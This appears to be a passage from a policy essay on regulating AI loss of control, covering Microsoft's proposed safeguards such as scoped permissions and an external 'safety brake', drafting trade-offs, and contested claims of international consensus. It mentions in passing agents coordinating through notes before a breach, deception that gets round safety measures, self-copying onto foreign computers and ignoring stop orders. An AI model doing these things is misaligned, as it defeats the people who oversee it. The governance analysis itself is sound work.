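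Microsoft's recommended safeguards would make rules about named behaviours easier to enforce. Every agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. If those permissions are written down, an inspector can compare what the agent did with what it was allowed to do. For the riskiest systems, a tested "safety brake", controlled by someone outside the agent, could pause, isolate or terminate it.

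Listing behaviours has a weakness, because somebody has to think of each one in advance. Before 2026, few drafters would have listed agents leaving notes for one another in a piece of internal software, yet those notes were an early step towards the Hugging Face breach. Companies might also train their models to avoid only the listed behaviours. Some losses of control involve no forbidden act. Bollinger and colleagues found that people check an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. A regulator would have to watch the people as well as the agent to notice this.

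If a drafter adds a general clause covering anything else that leaves people unable to direct, correct or stop a system, that clause describes loss of control in other words. The incident list that GCSP proposes illustrates this. It includes stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and deception that gets round safety measures, and ends with "a significant loss of control".

Which wording works better depends on the duty.

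| Duty | Concrete behaviours | Loss of control as a general term |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk beforehand | May miss routes that nobody has thought of | Makes the developer look for new routes |
| Report an incident | Gives staff a clear instruction | Companies may disagree about what counts |
| Restrict or ban a model | Gives a court something to check | Leaves too much to officials unless the law defines it closely |

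A single law could use the general term "loss of control" for assessment and name specific behaviours for reporting and restrictions. SB 53 does part of this by pairing a general entry on loss of control with a separate one on deception.

### Do the major powers agree on four risks?

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, launched its report on extreme AI risks in Geneva on July 6, 2026. According to the Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*, the group claims that governments broadly agree on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that people may be unable to control. If that were true, a government that added loss of control to its list would be doing little more than matching what other governments already recognise.

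ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) counts the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the EU among the governments moving in the same direction. The list is less impressive given what these governments have adopted. South Korea's law names neither CBRN weapons nor loss of control, and South Africa has withdrawn its draft policy. GCSP reports that Brazil has passed a law, but Brazil's bill on general-purpose AI had not passed by the end of July.

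GCSP lists the dangers under the heading "The four risks nobody disputes" and then calls the fourth "the most debated and difficult to define". That description is accurate, but it doesn't fit the heading. Governments may be just as divided over manipulation. The EU Code includes it, but it is missing from the AI Action Plan's list of dangers, Executive Order 14409, and the definitions of catastrophic risk in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. American legislators may be reluctant to regulate persuasion because doing so raises questions of free speech.

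There is no agreement yet on the proposed compute threshold either. The Strategic Foresight Group suggests a range of about 10^26 to 10^27 operations, but the EU's threshold is 10^25. Bessent's protocol with China is evidence of agreement between rivals, but it is about keeping models from dangerous people, so it does not support the claim about uncontrolled systems.

The report's claim is easier to defend if it means only that the same four topics keep appearing in official documents. ICT4Peace uses roughly this weaker wording in its account of the launch, describing four categories that "have begun to appear" across policy frameworks and scientific warnings. China's guidance and the EU Code both name loss of control, so a government that adds it would have precedent. But there is no agreed definition for it to adopt.

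Countries may not need a shared definition of loss of control to cooperate. Sundeep Waslekar, the report's main author, wants practical cooperation against the worst risks rather than a global AI regulator. GCSP points out that aviation and nuclear safety also began with narrow, practical measures. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) similarly bases its argument on past efforts to govern nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. For loss of control, a sensible narrow measure might be an agreement to warn other countries when an agent has copied itself onto foreign computers. China and the United States could both want that warning without agreeing on what control means.

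### Facts, priorities and trust

Some of these disputes are about facts. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, says that some AI self-improvement is already happening, while Kapoor and colleagues doubt that agents can yet do open-ended research. They could both be right, since an agent can speed up parts of AI research without being able to direct it. Two other questions are also largely factual: whether hacking tests would identify every dangerous agent, and whether anyone can measure loss of control well enough to set a threshold.

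Officials who agree on the evidence can still have different priorities because they value things differently. Suppose two officials agree that ransomware will cost their country billions of dollars next year, and that there is a 1% chance over the next decade of an AI disaster that kills a million people, which is an expected toll of 10,000 deaths. One may want to spend the next $100 million on protecting hospitals from ransomware, because the harm is certain and the remedy is known. The other may want to spend it on controlling agents, because the worst case would be permanent.

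Trust in government is a third source of disagreement, and it often looks like one of the other two. Senator Ted Cruz accepted that advanced AI was dangerous but blocked Mark Warner's bill because of the power it gave officials. Evidence of another escaped agent would not have addressed his objection, but a role for independent judges might have. Smith wants the government to be able to halt releases, yet complains about rules that businesses can't read. Those positions are consistent if he trusts officials more when they have to follow published rules.

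People need less trust in regulators to accept a rule that requires less. Someone who distrusts regulators and thinks runaway agents are unlikely could still accept a duty to report an agent that ignored an order to stop. But even someone who considers loss of control the greatest danger could oppose letting a single minister decide which models are too dangerous to exist.
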